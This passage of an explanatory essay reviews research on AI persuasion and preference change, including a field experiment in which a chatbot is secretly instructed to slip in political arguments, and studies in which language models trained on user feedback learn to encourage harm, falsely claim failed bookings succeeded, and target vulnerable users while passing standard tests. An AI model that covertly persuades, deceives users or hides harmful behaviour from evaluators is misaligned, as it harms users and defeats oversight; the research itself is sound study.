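| Sponsored books | No data | No data | Mostly, but the correction was incomplete |
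| Reducing polarisation | Opinions, for one month | No clear effect on generosity to opponents | No data |
| Writing assistants | No data | No data | Yes, but people learned only of the bias |
| X's algorithm | Indirect evidence | To accounts followed, which the feed itself promoted | No data |
| Less divisive feeds | No data after the change ended | No effect on empathy or support for violence | No data |

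Most of the gaps in the table are outcomes the studies did not measure, so the table is not evidence that AI can't change what people want. Only the donation study looked for a lasting change in conduct, and it found none after a single conversation of about ten minutes. Weeks or months of exposure seem more likely to change a desire, but the experiments that lasted that long did not check what remained afterwards or correct what people had come to believe.

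## What persuasion by AI amounts to across a population

In the neighbours' story, everyone with a vote uses the same assistant and discusses the plot with it. Large electorates aren't like that. Many voters never use a chatbot, and those who do mostly ask it about work, homework or what to cook. Experiments that pay people to talk about politics skip both steps, so we have to scale their results down to estimate what the same persuasion would do to an election. The simplest way is to multiply three numbers:

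population effect = share of people who use the system × share of users who have a persuasive exchange × average shift per exchange

Suppose 30% of voters use a chatbot, 10% of those users have a conversation in which it argues for a particular candidate, and each conversation raises the chance of voting for that candidate by 10 percentage points. The candidate's share of the vote then rises by 0.30 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.3 points. If these votes all come from a single rival, the gap between the two changes by 0.6 points, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. That would not change the result of most elections, but it would have been enough to reverse the 2020 result in Georgia, which Joe Biden won by about 0.24 points.

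The formula leaves out the fading of persuasion over time. In the British policy experiments, about 40% of the immediate shift remained after a month, which would reduce the 0.3-point effect to 0.12 points. Votes may also move less than ratings. Before the 2024 American election, a conversation with a chatbot changed stated voting intentions by about two points, which would give a population effect of 0.06 points before any fading.

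### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez and colleagues measured all of this together in a field experiment published in November 2026. They wanted to compare overt persuasion, in which a conversation is openly devoted to changing someone's view, with stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things.

They built their own chatbot platform, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For four weeks they paid participants to use it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips, so that people would get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

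- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a confidential instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one overt conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of basic income.

The chatbot had a confidential instruction to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no natural opening came up. The researchers paid every participant to have at least ten conversations a week.

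| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on a yes-or-no question about $1,500 a month | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per conversation that mentioned it | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

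The stealth effect on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero. The effect on the yes-or-no question, which comes closest to a vote, was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers counted support for the payment as a yes and a neutral or opposed answer as a no.

### Why the stealth effect was so small

Many participants never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

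When the chatbot mentioned the issue, it sometimes hedged instead of arguing its assigned side. Over the eight weeks, it argued that side in only 1.2 conversations per person on average, so a typical participant saw one or two short persuasive remarks.

The formula helps to separate the causes of the tenfold gap. Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who saw the chatbot argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, its effect on those who saw an argument was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. The overt conversation therefore had about five times the effect that the stealth remarks had on people who saw them. The remaining factor of two comes from lack of exposure.

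Fading probably explains part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas some stealth remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of seeing an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. But these people used the platform differently from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how long each effect lasted, but they dropped it because the first stealth effect was so small.

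The researchers found no sign that repetition made the assistant more persuasive. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no upward trend. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for arguments saw more of them than those with the fewest openings (an average of 1.87 against 0.78), but were no more persuaded. This is some of the only evidence on repeated persuasion by a familiar assistant, but two remarks in two months are too few to test the effect of repetition well.

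A side experiment suggests that a chatbot with a hidden agenda can shift attitudes when the subject does come up. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had confidential instructions to present social media as good for mental health to a randomly chosen half of them and to give the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was still 0.10, but after nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 and was indistinguishable from zero.

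On the individual questions, people who had talked to the slanted chatbot became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, a difference still detectable eight weeks later. Their support for banning under-16s from social media never detectably changed. They seem to have picked up a belief about the evidence without changing their minds about the ban.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

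Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into a political conversation. Their choice of basic income as a topic supports this conclusion. They chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into talk about money and work. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A chatbot would have fewer chances to bring up immigration or abortion, and people would probably be harder to persuade on those subjects.

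Users in the stealth group also rated the platform as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by about 0.11 or 0.12 standard deviations. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would presumably annoy more of its customers. However, the stealth group trusted the platform as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. Since the researchers were paying for weekly use, we can't tell whether dissatisfied users would have left. It also seems possible to steer people without their noticing, as most shoppers in the e-book experiment saw no bias in a chatbot that was pushing sponsored titles.

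The experiment is weaker evidence about what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. They did not train the model to persuade, although such training made a large difference in the British experiments, and they did not have it rely on biased sources. They tested one issue for eight weeks, on people who had used the chatbot for a month and whose consent form had warned them about persuasive material. A company could also tilt answers on many issues towards one party. The researchers reply that this would give outside auditors more chances to detect the bias, which assumes that someone is auditing.

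We can't learn from the experiment how a slanted chatbot affects people who come to it for political advice. Someone who asks how to vote on a ballot measure has raised the subject herself, and the chatbot may answer with several hundred words on it. Her situation is closer to the overt conversation than to a remark about basic income in the middle of a tax question. She may also be more trusting than a participant in a survey experiment, because nobody has told her that the chatbot has a side.

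The conclusion is therefore right as a warning against multiplying the effect of a paid conversation by the number of people who use chatbots. But it doesn't follow that the experiments overstate the effect on people who ask. How much that matters depends on how many people ask.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026. He listed his political principles and had the chatbot compare the Senate candidates against them. It told him that it shouldn't manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. Other voters used chatbots for local races that get little news coverage. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out information that supports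 the way someone already leans, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

Johnson was in a small minority. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports the results of a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults. Of that 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check claims they had come across, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That last group is 3.2% of adults (0.08 × 0.40).

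The people who are easiest to sway may be the least likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but only 9% of undecided voters said so. Many more people may get AI-written answers without looking for them, because 62% planned to use Google Search, which puts AI summaries above some of its results. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of respondents were not comfortable with choosing a candidate with a chatbot's help.

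Usage data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, at first seem to show much less political use. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May, about as much as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, politics' share rose by about 20%. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September, when 0.51% of American conversations were about elections and voting and 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation.

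These figures count conversations, but the formula requires the share of people who have at least one. That share can be large before an election even when the subject is rare in the logs. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, only 0.7% of conversations in the eight weeks concerned the midterms, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or almost one for every two participants. Some participants had several, so well under half had any.

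A conversation about politics isn't necessarily persuasive. Most of these users wanted information, and an accurate, balanced answer could help them judge. The evidence on whether they got such answers is mixed. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported just before the vote that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reported that MIT researchers thought it too early to say whether the answers were systematically biased, but warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

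Even a neutral chatbot can affect people. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. Those who used a nonpartisan guide reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party.

Campaigns have started trying to influence chatbots' answers to voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that strategists are publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. Velez told the paper that chatbots' answers probably favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. But he was reluctant to dismiss the tools, since most voters would otherwise do little research.

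### Campaign texts that answer back

Campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

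A person usually sends a campaign's first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells the service, said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If so, 0.5% to 2% of the people a campaign texts have a long conversation. By July his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

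In the table, we apply the formula to both channels and assume that each exchange raises the chance of voting for the favoured candidate by 10 points. This is generous, since the effect on voting intentions in the American experiment was about 2 points.

| Channel | Share reached | Share of those who have the exchange | Population effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative chatbot | 30% | 10% | 0.3 |
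| Adults who asked a chatbot how to choose | 8% | 40% | 0.32 |
| A campaign that texts every voter | 100% | 0.5% to 2% | 0.05 to 0.2 |

The middle row also assumes that every chatbot company favours the same candidate and that each of these conversations turns into advocacy. Nobody has shown that either happened in 2026. The last row describes something campaigns do openly, but people who reply to a candidate's text are unlikely to be typical voters. Many may already be supporters, in which case the main effect would be on whether they vote, much as it was with the petitions.

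AI texting could still matter because it is cheap. A campaign that relies on volunteers has to choose whom to contact, whereas software can answer everyone who replies, within seconds and in any language. It might increase the number of exchanges far more than the effect of each one. Some people in the business doubt even this, and told NPR that voters find political texts annoying and that better writing won't change that.

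### The sceptics' case

Doubts about mass persuasion are older than chatbots. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the predicted effects of AI on the 2024 elections did not appear, and that earlier research gave good reason to expect this. They cite a review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, and it was zero again in nine new experiments that Kalla and Broockman ran themselves. (Kalla later worked on the basic income experiment.)

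Repeated exposure doesn't seem to make political advertising much more effective. In another experiment they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only very small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

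Simon and Altay offer several explanations. Many people become loyal to a party early in life and interpret new information through that loyalty. Those with little interest in politics are hard to reach because they have so much else to watch and read. People also discount sources they distrust. In one experiment, repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. Even when people change a belief, they often don't change their vote. Fact-checks reliably correct misperceptions but barely change how people feel about a candidate. In the terms used earlier, someone's preference for a candidate may not depend on the belief that changed.

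One reply is that conversations with AI are more powerful than the tools in those field experiments. A chatbot can answer objections, which an advertisement can't, and in typed conversations the best models have been more persuasive than professional canvassers. But this reply concerns only the last number in the formula, while much of the sceptics' argument is about the first two. Making a chatbot more persuasive has no effect if nobody talks about politics with it.

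A better reply is that some voters now start these conversations themselves. Johnson spent an evening talking to ChatGPT, whereas advertisers have to interrupt people who would rather be doing something else. Distrust is also less of a problem when someone has chosen the source and already relies on it for help with meals and job applications.

The sceptics' evidence also has limits. The zero average applies to choices between candidates in general elections, where most voters can learn much of what they want to know from a party label. It is weaker evidence about primaries, ballot measures and obscure local offices, and voters told NPR that they turn to chatbots for races with little news coverage. The overt conversation about basic income moved answers to a policy question by 21 points, at least for a few minutes, which suggests that people can hold a view loosely when their party hasn't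 given them one.

The experience of 2024 is also becoming a poor guide. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that the share of American adults who use chatbots grew from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026. If that share keeps growing, the first number in the formula will rise even if people stay as hard to persuade.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects, as the sceptics do, that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. It predicts larger political effects from two other uses of AI. Groups with few resources can produce propaganda and monitor people more cheaply, and governments that control AI's development could build their preferred account of events into the models. Experiments that measure how much a single conversation shifts people's opinions would miss both effects.

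Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. A sceptic could fairly say that almost anything can decide a race that close, including the weather, so AI adds little to the uncertainty of elections. But the weather doesn't reliably favour one side, so a company or campaign that could produce even a third of a point on demand would have an influence over close races that chance gives no one.

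## Systems trained to satisfy preferences that they can also change

In most of the cases so far, somebody chose which way to push people's preferences, but preferences can also shift without anyone choosing a direction, as when a video feed made Carla care about parking. Suppose a company trains an assistant to earn high ratings, and a user asks it to find her a flat with a garden. The assistant can earn a good rating by finding one, or by convincing her that gardens are a nuisance and offering any of the many flats without one. The rating measures only how pleased she is, so training favours whichever approach is easier.

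A training goal creates an influence incentive if changing the user's preferences is the best way to score well on it. The incentive can exist even if everyone at the company wants to give users what they want.

### A model in which the person changes too

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the rule for calculating the reward never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let that rule depend on the person's current frame of mind. Their model has five parts:

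- S, the possible states of the world outside the person
- Θ, the person's possible frames of mind, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T, which gives the probability of each next state and next frame of mind, given the current ones and the system's action
- R_θ, the reward function for frame of mind θ, which scores what the system does as a person in that frame of mind would

Because T covers frames of mind as well as states, an action can change the standard the person will use to judge later actions. A person in one frame of mind can also judge what happens to her in another. For example, someone sober can have views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

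A frame of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so Ben's new belief about the soil and Carla's new concern for parking would both count as changes in θ. The model does not distinguish derived preferences from basic ones.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy, π, which is its rule for choosing actions, with a policy of doing nothing, π₀. The system influences the person if

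P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

Under this definition, a system influences a person if their frames of mind are likely to develop differently with the system than without it. The comparison matters because Carla might have come to care about parking anyway, perhaps after buying a car. Influence in this sense need not be bad, since a good maths tutor has a lot of it. The definition is hard to apply to a feed, because a feed has to show posts in some order and no order obviously counts as doing nothing.

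### How Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural frame of mind. The table gives his score for each action.

| Bob's frame of mind | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
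| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, as a recommender system does when it counts clicks. The first conspiracy theory subtracts 100 from the total, because Bob is still in his natural frame of mind when he sees it. Each later one adds 100.

| Number of steps | Total from doing nothing | Total from showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
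| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

From the third step on, influence yields a higher total than doing nothing. Over H steps, it yields 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so the difference grows by 90 with each step.

By the natural Bob's standards, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300 and three steps of nothing are worth 30. By the influenced Bob's standards, they are worth 300 and −300. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

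Even if the scores are accurate, the running total shows that Bob gains more than he loses only if 100 points from the influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 from the natural Bob. Letting the natural Bob object more strongly would not solve this problem. If he could change his score to −1,000 to stop the system, the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

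A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge (−100), but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more (100 each time). Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. A rule based only on the numbers can't treat the two cases differently, so designers need other information about what makes a change acceptable.

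### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Influencing Bob raises the system's score only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so shortening its planning horizon might seem to solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 lends this some support. It covers cases with two frames of mind in which nothing happens by chance and a particular action permanently moves the person into the second. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the total score will change the person.

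A system loses a limited number of points by changing someone's preferences, but it gains points at every step afterward. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds one point per step, the system recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. If each opening of an app counts as one step, someone who opens it ten times a day reaches that total in just over three months.

But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later. Suppose a reader who trusts a news feed gives an ordinary story 5 points and a clickbait headline 8. After one disappointing clickbait story, she gives everything 1 point. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A system that looks two steps ahead sticks to ordinary stories, because 5 + 5 is more than 8 + 1. (These numbers are only for illustration, but Carroll and colleagues use the same kind of example and note that YouTube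 explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.)

Shortening the system's planning horizon prevents slow influence and reduces the incentive to change someone for later reward, but it can encourage influence that is rewarded immediately and does harm later. It also makes the system worse at tasks that require planning, such as teaching.

### Eight goals and how each one fails

If no horizon is safe, designers could change whose judgment the system tries to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals. In the table, θₜ is the person's frame of mind at step t, and H is the final step.

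| Goal | Judgment that scores each step | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment (θₜ) | Converts Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end (θ_H) | Converts Bob even over a single step |
| Initial | The person's at the start (θ₀) | Locks in old preferences, and can still change the person |
| Natural-shift | The one the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
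| Constrained | The person's at that moment, but the system may not influence her | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, with no regard for later steps | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | One frame of mind that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system can still push the person out of it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every frame of mind the person could reach | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

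The final goal is the most permissive. After a single conspiracy theory, the influenced Bob rates it 100 in retrospect, whereas the natural Bob rates a step in which the system does nothing only 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this goal to the common practice of training chatbots on ratings people give after reading the answers. A chatbot can then earn higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

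A system that scores everything by the person's initial preferences gains nothing from making her easier to please, but it can still change her, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. In the example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it, when he loses 10 points per step by his new standards. The natural-shift goal gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

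To meet the last goal in the table, a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every frame of mind the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that no other beats on all of those standards. This protects Bob, whose natural self prefers to be left alone, but it also leaves Diana on the sofa, because her tired self prefers to be left alone too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing a system could do would pass this test, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

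An assistant that helps too little is less worrying than one that makes people easier to please, at least when people can get help elsewhere. The examples also show only that each goal can fail, not how often it would. That depends on how easily real systems can change people and whether the systems learn to do so in training.

### Models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training finds. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already behaved safely in most of their tests. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings, often within a few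 rounds:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for things like drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
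- When users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to put them off the trip.

In the therapy and political conversations, the model pandered to what users already wanted. The other two settings come closer to giving the model an incentive to influence users. A user who no longer wants to visit New York won't mind that the assistant can't book her flight. In the smoking case, the simulated users gave better ratings after enjoying the harmful activity, so the model benefited from changing what they did. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

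They also ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

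Two attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

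All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how easily they would reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training can exploit if such users exist, but do not measure how many there are. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. The experiments did not test the slow influence described in Theorem 1.

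### Where flattery comes from

Agreeing with people is an even easier way to please them, since it doesn't require changing them. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it should correct them. Carroll and colleagues cite it as an existing behaviour that fits their model. Whether it is good evidence for an incentive to please depends partly on whether training on people's approval causes it.

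*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training on human preferences could make a chatbot more sycophantic. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot to score well. In an idealised version, this adjustment multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly the training favours high-reward answers. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

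Suppose a model agrees with 30% of users' false claims, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β = 1, the rate of agreement rises to 0.3e ÷ (0.3e + 0.7), or about 54%. Training harder, with β = 2, raises it to 76%, even though the raters' bias is the same.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level. In the example, the trained model would still agree with 30% of false claims, because the penalty is not designed to remove existing sycophancy.

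Other studies suggest that much of a model's sycophancy is present before it is trained on people's choices between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from ordinary text and example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after the later training on choices. That later training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

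These averages leave out a difference that matters for politics. One model's score for agreeing with users' opinions rose from 80% after training on example answers to 94% in its final version, and another's rose from 85% to 94%. Most of the first model's increase came after the training on choices, so this training can't fully explain it.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included someone's wrong answer, even models trained only on ordinary text moved towards it, and they moved further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But those models largely kept their answers when the user simply objected afterwards, while every version with further training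 gave way more often. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models abandoned answers they had held firmly about as often as ones they had held loosely.

People's choices also favour agreement less than many researchers assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of people's choices between AI answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in one collection and a slight disadvantage in another. How much a model learns to agree with users may therefore depend on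 whose preferences the company collects and how.

The same researchers found a larger effect when a model had information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. In the large British experiments described earlier, a stored profile increased persuasion by less than half a point. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that personal information may increase an assistant's agreement with its user more than its ability to change the user's mind.

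The flattery in today's chatbots is only weak evidence that training on approval creates incentives to influence users, because much of it seems to have other causes. But it can still affect people. Yang and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. If Elsa already wants a car park and her assistant praises her reasons every week, she may end up wanting it more, even though nobody set out to persuade her.

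### An adviser that wants its user to feel good

An adviser can also distort what people believe by trying to please them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, August 2026), a theoretical paper, models an AI that has more information than its user about some relevant fact. The AI's goal combines accuracy with how well off the user thinks she is, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe.

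Suppose a voter would like to believe that a tax cut will pay for itself. If she is sophisticated, she expects the AI to lean that way and discounts its optimism. She still learns less than she could, because the AI's advice also becomes less responsive to the facts, and she can't recover information it never gave her. If she is naive, she takes its optimism as evidence about the tax cut, and her political preferences distort her factual beliefs. If voters on the other side are equally naive, each group moves further towards what it wanted to believe, and the two become more polarised.

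The model also predicts that better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. Greater sophistication can help users interpret advice but make the advice itself worse. It also predicts that the distortion matters most when someone's prior beliefs conflict with her political preferences, and least when they coincide. For example, a voter who favours the tax cut but suspects it will cost money is more at risk than one who is sure it will pay for itself. This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers, in which people hear what they already think.

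These conclusions are deduced from assumptions about the AI's goal, not from observations of chatbots. Egorov and Sonin suggest testing them by independently varying the political preferences and prior beliefs that a user states, without changing the underlying facts, and seeing how the advice changes.

### Budgets for influence

Later proposals accept that AI will influence people and try to set limits. Kanwal and Tran, whose distinction between kinds of preference came up earlier, object that the unambiguously desirable goal would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

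- It should not set her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values against one another.
- She should not regret the result when she judges it by her preferences at the end.
- It should not change her preferences by more than a set amount, or too quickly.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third constraint limits the distance between the preferences designers expect a user to have with the system and those they expect under some baseline. The distance at each step must stay below one limit, and the sum across steps must stay below another. The baseline can be no system at all or an alternative, such as a human tutor in place of an AI teaching assistant.

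A budget alone can't distinguish Bob from Diana, because the change is the same size in both cases. The constraint on factual beliefs can, if the conspiracy theories are false and the exercise advice is sound. This is an improvement because it uses information missing from the scores. The constraint would also protect Ben if the soil is fine.

It would not protect Carla, who has learned nothing false and doesn't regret her vote, since by April she wants the car park. Judging the result by her final preferences has the same weakness as the final goal, because a system can win approval by changing the person who gives it. That leaves the budget as her main protection. The change in her may exceed the limit if the baseline is a month without the assistant, but may fall within it if the baseline is a month of talking to Elsa, who also wants a car park.

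Kanwal and Tran let designers choose the baseline and the limits, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments. They add that a baseline without intervention can be the wrong one when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Their constraints make the dilemma easier to manage but don't resolve it, because someone still has to decide which changes in a person count as improvements.

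## Which preferences should measure welfare when preferences can be changed

Suppose that Maya, the user who asked the assistant for a flat with a garden, can afford one, but finding it would take the assistant more effort than talking her out of wanting it. For several weeks the assistant dwells on weeds, slugs and noisy hedge trimmers, until she no longer wants a garden and happily rents a cheaper flat without one. Theories of welfare disagree about whether she is better off, for much the same reason that no single training goal suited both Bob and Diana.

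The table gives Maya's score for each flat out of 10, before and after the assistant changed her tastes.

| Flat | By her old tastes | By her new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| With a garden | 9 | 5 |
| Cheaper, without a garden | 4 | 10 |

If welfare means getting what one actually prefers, whether Maya is better off depends on when her preferences are measured. By her old tastes, the cheaper flat is 5 points worse than the one with a garden, and by her new tastes it is 5 points better. A company that relies on user ratings would compare the 10 she gives the cheaper flat now with the 9 she would have given the garden flat if nobody had changed her mind, and conclude that the assistant made her slightly better off.

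### Wants that producers create

Economists debated this question about advertising long before chatbots. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) disputed the idea that rich countries must keep producing more because people keep wanting more. He imagined a man whose demons give him a passion each morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. If he did nothing to bring on the demons, we should applaud anyone who finds him the goods. But if he cultivated the demons, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

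Galbraith thought that modern economies resemble the second case, because people come to want what their neighbours have and firms advertise to create demand for what they make. His formal conclusion is only that we can't assume people are better off at a higher level of production, because they may have more wants to satisfy. Elsewhere he goes further and argues that wants can't be urgent if advertisers have to create them, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food.

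In a 1961 essay reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), Friedrich Hayek replied that this stronger conclusion doesn't follow. He argued that our innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to like them. If learned wants were unimportant, literature would be too.

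Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. He argued that each firm is only one influence among many, since its rivals try to persuade people to want other things and people learn from one another's example. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want.

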